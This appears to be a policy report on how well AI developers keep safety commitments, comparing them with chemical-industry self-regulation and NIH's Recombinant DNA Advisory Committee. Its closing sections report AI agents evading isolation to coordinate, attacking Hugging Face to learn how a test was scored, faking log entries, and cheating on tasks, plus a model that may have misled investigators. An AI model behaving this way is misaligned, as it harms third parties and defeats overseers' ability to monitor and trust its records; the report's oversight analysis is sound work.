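Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Protecting weights was the worst-kept promise by both of the paper's figures for it. The lower figure counts the software company Palantir as having scored zero, and the higher one counts it as having received full marks.

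The highest score is slightly inflated because half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images but still received the points for marking such material. The other eight averaged 84 percent, which was still higher than the companies' score on any other commitment.

Companies mostly did well where a promise cost little or helped sales. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. All 16 belonged to a forum for developing safety standards, through a consortium run by a US government institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government and had tested their models for every kind of danger the commitments listed. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws does not fit this pattern, because bounties are fairly cheap and work better when people know about them.

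### How public documents bias the scores

If 12 of the 16 companies protected their weights well but only half of those published evidence of it, the researchers would find six. Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, since the description might help a thief, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. So the true figure for weight security is probably higher than the study's, though outsiders can't tell how much higher.

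Some scores are probably too generous. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed about themselves and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They rejected some claims, including one from Salesforce, which had not said that its bounty programme covered AI systems. But a company that described a practice convincingly and then neglected it would have kept its point. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

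Scoring from documents also favours companies with the staff to write them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The members may well be more careful, but they may also be better at describing what they do. The study cannot separate these two explanations.

The scores also don't show that the promises changed any company's behaviour, because some companies would have tested their models or published reports anyway. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they have done to meet each commitment. Anthropic already keeps a web page listing its promises and what it has done about them, which makes checking easier, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's word.

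### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

One promise in the 2024 Seoul commitments is easy to check. The 16 signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers seven of them. By then, 16 months after the deadline, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not, and the institute was still urging the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

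The promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits is much harder to check. Outsiders would need to know when a model reached a limit and which safeguards the company had in place then. For OpenAI's Astra, they would need to find out when the model's hacking ability became "Critical" and who could use it in the meantime. OpenAI has records of both, but outsiders mostly have to rely on its announcements.

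Researchers have therefore tended to grade the frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had not quantified how much risk they would accept or said which capabilities would make them pause.

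In the Future of Life Institute's broader index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) puts its score at 2.66 on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Anthropic also had the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, while two companies got an F.

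The reviewers' complaints are more useful than the grades. They found that OpenAI's leaders could override its safety advisory group, and that outsiders could not tell which body within Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. They also found that xAI's framework had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release, so a company following it could miss a limit without breaking any promise.

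Neither assessment audits compliance, though, so a company could earn a good grade for an ambitious framework that it ignores or a poor grade for a modest one that it follows exactly. Companies can also change their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so anyone who checks a company only against its current framework will miss its earlier promises.

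The index has its own biases. The institute campaigns for a slowdown, and the experts were free to decide how to weigh the evidence. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the index's survey, and three of them took the last three places. Not responding may have lowered their grades, or they may have had little to report. Mistral said the method did not suit its approach of letting people download and modify its models.

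### The September 2026 White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four duties, which outsiders could check roughly as follows:

| Duty | What outsiders could look for | What they would not see |
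|---|---|---|
| Monitor models in training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | A description of the controls; incidents at other organisations | Incidents that stay inside the company |
| Give an internal team the job of checking the controls | The team's leader and powers | Whether managers overrule it |
| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | The auditor's name, instructions and any published report | Findings the company keeps private |
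| Have an independent board committee oversee the work | The members and their financial ties | What the committee hears and decides |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The six companies could therefore hire six auditors who test different things, and nobody could compare the results.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already had internal safety teams, so some of the duties may require little new work.

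Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting, it asked one of its members, Emil Michael of the Department of War, to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

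The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force met the signatories on 3 December and announced the first deadlines. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their promise to have a board committee review their compliance by that date is weaker, because they say only that they "will aim" to do so.

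These dates are an improvement because they make it clear when a company is late. The 2023 commitments had no deadlines of this kind. But the White House announcement includes no requirement that the auditors publish anything. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would go further by letting the government block dangerous models.

Signing together also carries a legal risk. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

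### Free riding in the chemical industry

After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, the public became more suspicious of the whole chemical industry. Canada's chemical trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, and its American counterpart adopted it in 1988. Members had to pledge to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and similar matters. At first they assessed their own progress, and for at least the first decade the American association expelled no one for falling short.

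Programmes like this tempt members to free ride, or enjoy a shared benefit without paying for it. Suppose ten companies belong, and each can spend $3 million on safety. Each company's spending improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $1 million to every member. If all ten spend the money, each pays $3 million and gains $10 million. But a member that stops spending saves $3 million and loses only $1 million. If every member does this, the industry will soon no longer deserve its reputation.

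AI developers face the same temptation to sign a commitment and then do very little to keep it. The Western Journal quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the White House accord should give people more confidence in the technology "each lab is building". A signatory that did very little would share in that confidence.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care had reduced pollution. American factories have to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the EPA every year. The researchers used these reports to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to the more toxic chemicals and adjusting for each factory's size and line of business. Pollution fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

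This does not prove that joining made companies worse. Members tended to be large, well-known firms, and they may have joined because they had a pollution problem to explain. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared several trade associations' programmes and found that Responsible Care had attracted the heavier polluters, while a forestry programme that did expel members had not.

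In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. After trying to correct for companies' reasons for joining, they found that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable non-members' plants. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, published the same year, they found that the programme had reduced accidents considerably. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

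If that is right, AI developers will work hardest on the dangers that would embarrass or harm them directly, such as their agents breaking into another company's computers. They will be less careful about risks that fall mostly on other people or that nobody can trace to one developer. The American chemical association later required its members to be certified by outside auditors, a step that the AI accord includes from the start.

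King and Lenox could do their study only because a law made members and non-members report the same figures. No similar law makes AI developers report, for example, how many times their models got around security controls during training. The incident reports that Michael is working on could begin to provide this kind of data, but they would be much more useful if they also covered developers that did not sign the accord.

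### What NIH could see in 1980 and outsiders can see now

In 1980 NIH depended mostly on the committee lists, registered experiments and production plans that biotechnology firms chose to send it. It could not identify the firms that stayed out of its scheme, and it could not easily test a firm's bacteria without the firm's help.

Outsiders can now find the companies and test their products more easily. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how released models behave, which did not require any company to open its records. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to cheat on tasks 0.8 percent of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself, though it has also developed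 new tests with Nvidia, whose open model was the easiest to hijack with hidden instructions.

Tests like these provide little evidence of whether companies keep most of their promises, which concern the security of the weights, the models that a company uses only internally and the decisions it makes before a release. NIH in 1980 was often better able to check such matters than an ordinary outsider is today, because firms sent it confidential plans. OpenAI and Anthropic have given a US government institute access to their models for testing, and both have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but the public still depends on what the institute and the evaluators are allowed to report.

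By January 2027, outsiders should be able to learn whether the six signatories have hired auditors, if the companies or the White House tell them. NIH similarly learned about biosafety committees from the firms.

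## Keeping an advisory committee credible

Biotechnology firms that sent their plans to NIH in the 1980s were seeking the opinion of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The committee could only advise, so its influence depended on whether scientists, companies and the public trusted it. Between 1978 and 2019, NIH changed who sat on the RAC, how much of its work was public and how much say it had over experiments. Anyone who sets up an advisory body for AI will have to decide the same three things.

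### Members from outside biology

Almost all the RAC's first members were scientists. In December 1978, a week after a revised version of the Guidelines took effect, NIH appointed 14 more members, six of them non-biologists, according to Johnson. The revision also required NIH to publish any proposed change to the Guidelines at least 30 days before the RAC met. The members discussed the proposal and the public's comments in open session, and the NIH director made the final decision.

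It is hard to tell how much difference the new members made. The enlarged committee supported compulsory rules for private firms in 1979 and refused to make the Guidelines voluntary for universities in 1982, so it did not always give researchers what they wanted. But it still took a narrow view of its job. In June 1982 it declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because a 1972 treaty already prohibited such weapons. *Watch on human experiments* (Budiansky, 1984) described the RAC as still "dominated by scientists and physicians".

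### The frost-preventing bacteria

*Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves, makes a protein that helps ice form just below freezing. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for it. They hoped the altered bacteria, sprayed on a crop, would crowd out the ordinary ones and protect the plants from light frosts.

NIH at first banned the release of recombinant organisms outdoors, but from 1978 its director could make exceptions on the RAC's advice. In October 1982 the committee supported a field test proposed by Lindow and Panopoulos by only seven votes to five, with two abstentions. Members had asked, among other things, whether the bacteria might affect rainfall. The director put off a decision. Lindow and Panopoulos then cut the number of test sites from six to one, and on 11 April 1983 the RAC supported the revised proposal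 by 19 votes to none. The director approved the test that June.

Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed much of genetic engineering, sued with several other plaintiffs. On 16 May 1984 John Sirica, a federal judge in Washington, halted the test and barred NIH from approving similar ones. He thought NIH had probably broken the law requiring federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, because it had approved the test without a formal environmental assessment. He did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. In 1985 an appeals court lifted the wider ban but upheld the halt to Lindow's test, criticising how little NIH had written about whether the bacteria might spread. Lindow sprayed the bacteria on potato plants in 1987, with no known harm.

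So a unanimous vote of experts did not settle the matter, because the judges wanted to see the reasoning on the question that worried people and NIH could show them very little. Budiansky reports that the staff of a congressional subcommittee led by Al Gore questioned whether the RAC had the expertise or the capacity to handle many proposals from industry.

Lindow's corporate sponsor, AGS, asked the RAC in early 1984 to review its own similar test. The committee planned a closed session to protect the company's information, though several members wanted to keep as much of the session open as possible. Rifkin went to court again, and an appeals panel ordered the RAC not to discuss the proposal until it had given proper notice and explained why any part of the meeting should be closed.

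AGS had gone to the RAC voluntarily, and it faced a lawsuit and a delay as a result. An AI company that volunteers its plans to a public committee would run the same risk, which it could avoid by staying away. Openness makes a committee's advice more credible, but if review is optional, openness also gives companies a reason not to seek that advice.

### Reviewing gene therapy in public

In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients in Israel and Italy for an inherited blood disease by altering their bone marrow cells. His university's review board for human research had rejected the plan, and he lost his federal research funding, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) adds that he had misled regulators.

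Two years later a presidential commission on bioethics suggested that the RAC might oversee such experiments. The RAC had time to do so because, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had turned out to be generally safe and the committee's original task was winding down. The presidential commission closed in 1983, which left nobody watching the field. In February 1984 the RAC voted overwhelmingly that any proposal to put recombinant DNA into people must come before the full committee. A smaller group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists would examine each proposal first.

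Steven Rosenberg, a surgeon at the National Cancer Institute, was among the first to go through this process. His team wanted to take immune cells from patients' tumours, add a marker gene with no therapeutic purpose, return the cells and track where they went. The Institute of Medicine notes that the team was reluctant to provide some of the safety information the RAC requested.

The RAC split over the proposal in 1988. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, Rosenberg recalls that James Wyngaarden, the NIH director, wanted unanimity for the first such experiment and ruled on 18 October that a split vote was not good enough. Rosenberg found this strange, since his own research group rarely agreed unanimously on anything contentious. But his team supplied more data, and on 9 December the RAC approved the experiment by 13 votes to none, with one abstention.

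At the committee's next meeting, Rifkin announced a lawsuit arguing that the review had been inadequate. Many disabled people came to support him, and he warned that the experiment would begin an era in which disabled people, minorities and workers would be genetically engineered. NIH settled the suit after several months, and Rosenberg's team treated the first patient on 22 May 1989.

Wyngaarden's demand delayed the experiment by less than two months and got the committee data it had lacked. It also gave the sceptics on the RAC influence, because the director would not overrule them just because they were outvoted. Budiansky describes a similar practice in 1984, when the official who received the RAC's advice generally declined to act on split votes. A requirement like this is an easy way to give an advisory body influence, but it would work badly on a committee with a member who intended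 to block everything.

The RAC reviewed companies' trials too. At one meeting in the 1990s, it considered Genzyme's plan to have cystic fibrosis patients inhale a virus carrying a working gene. Members worried that the virus would contaminate the surroundings, and The Pharma Letter's *RAC Approves Gene Therapies For Cancer, CF* reports that they made approval conditional on tests of how far it spread. They deferred a decision on another company's cancer treatment.

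By 1995 the RAC had recommended 113 gene therapy trials for approval, according to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). Supporters said the committee's openness made people trust the technology. Gore wrote in 1985 that the creation of the RAC had increased public confidence in biotechnology, but this was a sympathetic politician's impression, formed before the committee had approved any trials in people. The better evidence for public review is that it made researchers produce safety data.

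### Losing the power to approve trials

The FDA had been building up its own review of gene therapy, and by the mid-1990s researchers needed permission from both bodies. The two worked differently:

| | RAC and NIH | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose trials they covered | Those with NIH money or at institutions that received it for recombinant DNA research | Everyone's |
| Whom they dealt with | The scientist running the trial | The sponsor, often a company |
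| Power to stop a trial | None in law, though NIH could withhold funding | Yes |
| Discussion | Mostly public | Mostly confidential, by law |

In 1995 Harold Varmus, then NIH director, asked an outside group to assess the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The group advised him that the RAC's review of every gene therapy trial duplicated the FDA's work, but that it should continue to examine novel trials in public. The RAC had already voted that March to stop reviewing routine trials. In 1996 Varmus proposed abolishing the committee. He eventually kept it, but from October 1997 even novel trials no longer needed its approval.

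The RAC could still select unusual trials for public discussion, and it chose about one in ten. But researchers could start treating patients once the FDA and two local boards agreed, so the discussion might come too late to change anything. In July 2000, an NIH working group reported that the loss of approval power had probably done harm. The RAC could no longer show through its decisions which kinds of trial were acceptable. Serving on it became less attractive, and many people felt that researchers had been told its recommendations were unimportant.

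Yet when the working group pressed RAC members on whether they wanted the power back, it found that they mainly wanted an assurance that nobody would enter a novel trial until they had discussed it. An advisory committee may not need a veto, then, if the people deciding have to wait for its advice.

### Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, which he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999, as a volunteer in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, he was infused with a disabled cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He died four days after the infusion, apparently because of the treatment. Researchers regard his death as the first directly caused by gene therapy.

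The RAC had examined this trial in 1995, while it still had the power to approve it. Some members disliked the plan to infuse the virus straight into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to use a vein elsewhere. The FDA later preferred the original route, and the trial went back to it. According to a New York Times account in November 1999, nobody told the RAC. No one can say whether the agreed route would have saved Gelsinger.

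Financial interests further damaged public trust. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo, a company that helped fund the institute and had rights to some of its discoveries. Press reports put his stake at up to 30 percent, and the university held a few percent. Wilson denied that money had influenced the trial, and a colleague treated the patients. No one has shown that the financial interests caused Gelsinger's death, but they gave the people responsible for the trial a reason to want it to succeed. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* lists financial conflicts among the questions raised by the death, along with informed consent and whether researchers kept to their approved plans.

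NIH was in a poor position to judge conflicts of interest. When a university found one, NIH received only an assurance that the university had resolved it, and had to ask for any details. The working group observed that even a perception of bias would harm public confidence in the field's integrity. An AI advisory committee will have the same trouble reassuring the public if it hears only that a company has dealt with its conflicts.

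### How many adverse events NIH had seen

The NIH Guidelines required researchers to report every serious adverse event, such as a death or serious illness during a trial, to NIH immediately. After Gelsinger died, NIH wrote to about 70 investigators who were delivering genes by the same or a similar method and asked for their safety data. It then received many reports that should have been filed earlier.

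People usually summarise the result by saying that researchers had properly reported only 39 of 691 events. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* says NIH had never seen 652 of the 691, which leaves 39, or 5.6 percent. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, also gives the figure of 39 and says the events happened over seven years.

The charity says the 691 events came from American gene therapy experiments generally, but NIH had asked about trials like Gelsinger's, so the total probably leaves out many events in other trials. Gene therapy did not necessarily cause these events, since most of the patients were already very ill and some would have died anyway. California Healthline says that federal law required the reports, but the requirement came from the Guidelines, which were a condition of NIH funding.

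The missing reports may still have reached the FDA, which ran its own system and required rapid reports only of events that were serious, unexpected and associated with the treatment. A researcher could have satisfied the FDA and still have broken NIH's rule, which required immediate reporting. This makes the 39 look less like evidence of a cover-up, though compliance with NIH's rule was still dismal.

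Some companies had also been marking their reports confidential, which kept them out of the RAC's public meetings. On 2 and 3 September 1999, two weeks before Gelsinger died, the committee agreed on a statement that nobody should mark any part of an adverse event report confidential.

The RAC had included summaries of adverse events in its minutes since 1997. For trials like Gelsinger's, those summaries can only have covered a small part of what was happening. Having experienced members and open meetings did not help the committee notice a pattern in reports it did not have.

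The FDA had more of the information but could rarely publish it. Lurie (2000), in *Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study*, argued that the FDA's secrecy was therefore the real issue, and that the debate over who should report to NIH evaded it. NIH had to keep secret any report it received from the FDA, but could release what it obtained directly. According to California Healthline, NIH published reports of strokes and other serious side effects in the drug company Schering-Plough's liver cancer trials six weeks after the FDA had put those trials on hold.

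Designers of AI incident reporting will have to choose between these arrangements. Companies will tell an agency more if it promises secrecy, but then outside experts cannot check its judgement. The biotechnology record suggests giving the agency the full reports and also requiring a public version without trade secrets. It also suggests checking that the reports arrive, because researchers ignored a clear rule for years and nobody at NIH seems to have realised how many reports were missing.

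### What NIH repaired after 1999

The RAC's members disagreed about what to do. Seachrist, who covered their meeting for the trade publication BioWorld, reports that stricter reporting standards met resistance even from members of the group that had drafted them. NIH's working group also split. Some members thought only the FDA should receive the reports, to avoid duplication. Three others wanted an agency to publish every serious event as soon as possible, whatever the apparent cause, with patients' names removed. Most wanted NIH to keep receiving reports but have experts interpret the data before presenting it to the public.

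The working group agreed unanimously that no patient should enter a trial until the RAC had finished its review. To achieve this without giving the RAC a veto, the group proposed that a university's biosafety committee could not approve a trial before that review was finished. Researchers who rejected the RAC's advice would have to explain why in public. NIH changed the order of review in 2000.

The committee did useful work under this arrangement. It gathered the safety data on the type of virus that Gelsinger had received, and published an *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002). In 2004 NIH opened a public database of gene therapy trials. The RAC had less formal power than in 1995, but it could now give its advice early enough to be considered.

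### From novel trials to none

About a decade later, NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC still needed to review individual trials. The institute's committee reported in December 2013 that most trials no longer warranted public review and that existing regulators could ensure they were safe and ethical. It recommended keeping the RAC for truly novel trials, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. In 2016, NIH let local review boards decide which trials met the criteria for RAC review. In 2018 it proposed ending the reviews altogether, and it did so in April 2019.

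| Period | What the RAC did with a gene therapy trial |
|---|---|
| Until 1995 | Reviewed each one and voted on approval |
| 1995 to 1997 | Voted only on novel ones |
| 1997 to 2000 | Discussed novel ones, sometimes after treatment had begun |
| 2000 to 2016 | Discussed novel ones before treatment began |
| 2016 to 2019 | Discussed those that local boards thought needed it |
| From April 2019 | Nothing |

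Wilson defended the closure in an editorial titled "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done". Medical Xpress' *Is the end of the recombinant DNA Advisory Committee a good thing?* (2018) summarises his case. The committee had been essential while gene therapy was young, but its debates were often "theatrical", and its role increasingly overlapped with the FDA's as the field became part of the drug industry. Local committees would continue to check biosafety. Wilson had led the group that ran the trial in which Gelsinger died, so readers might reasonably discount his opinion of a body that had scrutinised him. But his main point doesn't depend on his word, because the FDA, unlike the RAC, covered every trial and could stop one.

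Gelsinger's father, Paul, asked NIH to keep the RAC's oversight. Hammond (2020) makes the fullest case against closing the committee in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*. Local committees consist mostly of people from the institution whose research they review, and he says the "public" members are often that institution's retired professors. Before 2019, a member worried about an experiment could refer it to the RAC, which would discuss it in front of outsiders, but afterward there was nowhere to refer it. Although Hammond wrote for the Third World Network, which campaigns on biosafety, the loss he describes is real, because the FDA does not review laboratory experiments and rarely discusses early trials in public.

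His defense of the RAC itself is less convincing. He complains that NIH both funds research and oversees it, that it appoints its own grant-holders as advisers, and that it has never punished an institution by ending its recombinant DNA funding. All of this was also true while the RAC existed. His remedy is an independent agency with legal power over private laboratories, which would be very different from the RAC.

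The defenders are right that the RAC no longer needed to review most trials, but the critics have the better argument about whether it should have kept reviewing the few that were fundamentally new. The Institute of Medicine's committee agreed on both points, and NIH cut back review further than the committee had advised.

### Explaining the decline

The RAC's supporters and critics offer several reasons for its decline, each of which explains a different part of it. Routine review ended in 1995 because researchers had by then used many of the same viruses repeatedly and the early safety fears had not come true. But Gelsinger died four years later, after people had begun to call the field reasonably safe, so a good record was a weak reason to stop examining novel trials.

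The FDA's growing role best explains why the RAC lost its power to approve trials in 1997, since requiring two federal approvals for one trial is hard to justify when only one has the force of law. That role does not explain why public discussion had to end as well, because the FDA offered little of it. The FDA was also consulting its own outside advisers less often. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites research finding that the agency consulted advisory committees on 55 percent of new drug approvals in 2010 and 6 percent in 2021.

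Companies had reason to find the RAC slow, and supporters of the 1995 change described double review as time-consuming. There is less evidence that industry brought about the closure. The RAC itself voted for the first reduction in its work, and Hammond, who believes that industry and universities both want weaker oversight, describes NIH's leaders as eager to hand the job to the FDA. Varmus's 1996 proposal suggests that NIH had begun to lose interest much earlier. NIH strengthened the committee again after Gelsinger's death, so its interest did not decline steadily, but the decline helps to explain why nobody in charge fought for the public meetings in 2018.

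If Congress gives an agency the power to block dangerous AI models, an AI advisory committee will probably lose its role, as biotechnology's did. Officials will see its reviews as duplicating the agency's, and they'll be partly right. The committee's public discussions are most likely to disappear, because the agency can do its job without them and companies would rather avoid them. A law could protect these discussions by requiring the agency to hear from the committee in public before deciding on a new kind of system.

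### The successor committee up to 2026

NIH replaced the RAC with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which first met in December 2019. It advised on broad subjects, such as genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations, and did not review individual experiments. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* puts the committee's cost at roughly $420,000 a year, half of it for staff.

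In May 2025 Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, emailed the members of NExTRAC that he was winding the committee down, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. It last met on 29 September. The first item in NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) is a recognition of the committee's accomplishments. The members then presented two years of work on involving the public in medical research, and Bhattacharya praised them for addressing a top priority, rebuilding public trust.

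The committee's legal status is less clear. NIH had filed a new charter for it five days before that meeting, and in August 2026 its website still listed the charter and 14 members, with no notice of termination. The charter expires in September 2027 unless NIH renews it. Abrams nonetheless counts NExTRAC among the health committees that the Trump administration terminated or overhauled.

NExTRAC was one of many federal advisory committees to be shut down. The health department ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025, including 49 at NIH. According to WYSO's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), the White House called the committees it dissolved across the government "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". Because the cuts were so broad, NExTRAC's end is little evidence about the quality of its advice, but it does show how easily an administration can remove a committee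 that exists at an agency's discretion.

NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines. It published a draft biosafety policy in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). The policy would cover natural disease-causing organisms as well as genetically modified ones, but like the Guidelines it would bind only institutions that NIH supports. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH. At present, people have to request reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

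That would give the public more raw information than the RAC had in 1999. But the information would be harder to interpret, because the reports would be spread across hundreds of websites and no national committee would meet in public to discuss them.

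## Getting independent scrutiny inside AI companies

AI has never had a public review committee like the RAC. Developers have mostly chosen their own outside critics and negotiated with each one over what it could see and publish. By December 2026, a few outsiders could see much of what went on inside two of the companies, but they were not the few directors who could hold back a release.

### Councils and boards

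In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on AI ethics. Google picked the members, planned four meetings that year and promised to publish a summary of the discussions. The council could not block anything. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, who ran the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

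OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who became the committee's chair in 2024, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Directors with a duty to the company's investors may be reluctant to delay a product.

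Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct influence. Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023. They choose their successors and own no stake in the company. They cannot order anyone to stop training a model, but the board majority they elect could in principle replace an executive who ignored a danger. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

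Both bodies depend on someone telling them what is happening in the laboratory. Outside testers can help with that.

### Testing models from outside

OpenAI says in a post on external testing that since GPT-4 it has supported independent tests of its models before release. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British government institutes, METR and two other private groups had tested early versions of its o3 model. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't need the companies' money. They can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons. But the companies gave them access voluntarily, and the institutes had no power to block a release.

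Tests of a nearly finished model also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. The danger a model poses can also depend on how well the company monitors it, and outsiders cannot learn that by asking the model questions.

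METR had begun to examine companies as well as models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the chains of thought in which a model writes out its reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public information could appear in the public one.

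### The inquiry after the Hugging Face attack

At the end of July, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. METR took no payment, but the team accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

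OpenAI agreed to seven questions, including one it had asked the researchers to add. The agreement excluded some of the most important matters: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry that traced the causes could take weeks or months. This inquiry took six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits.

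For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers noted in a draft that their data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. The researchers estimated that the full set covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board they had used to coordinate. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more transcripts, though it also had reason to avoid a published complaint about missing evidence.

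The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which the company said it had also closed to its own staff. They had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

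The report still added a lot to what the public knew. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the agents' test was scored, not to steal the answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The researchers also found that roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained small entries that the agents had faked, which is worrying because companies rely on such records to see what their models have done.

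One of the most useful findings came from several OpenAI researchers, who said in conversation that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This was evidence of a wider pattern, although whether one existed was officially out of scope.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. OpenAI also wrote its own account, partly based on their work. The researchers did not see that account before publication or check its claims.

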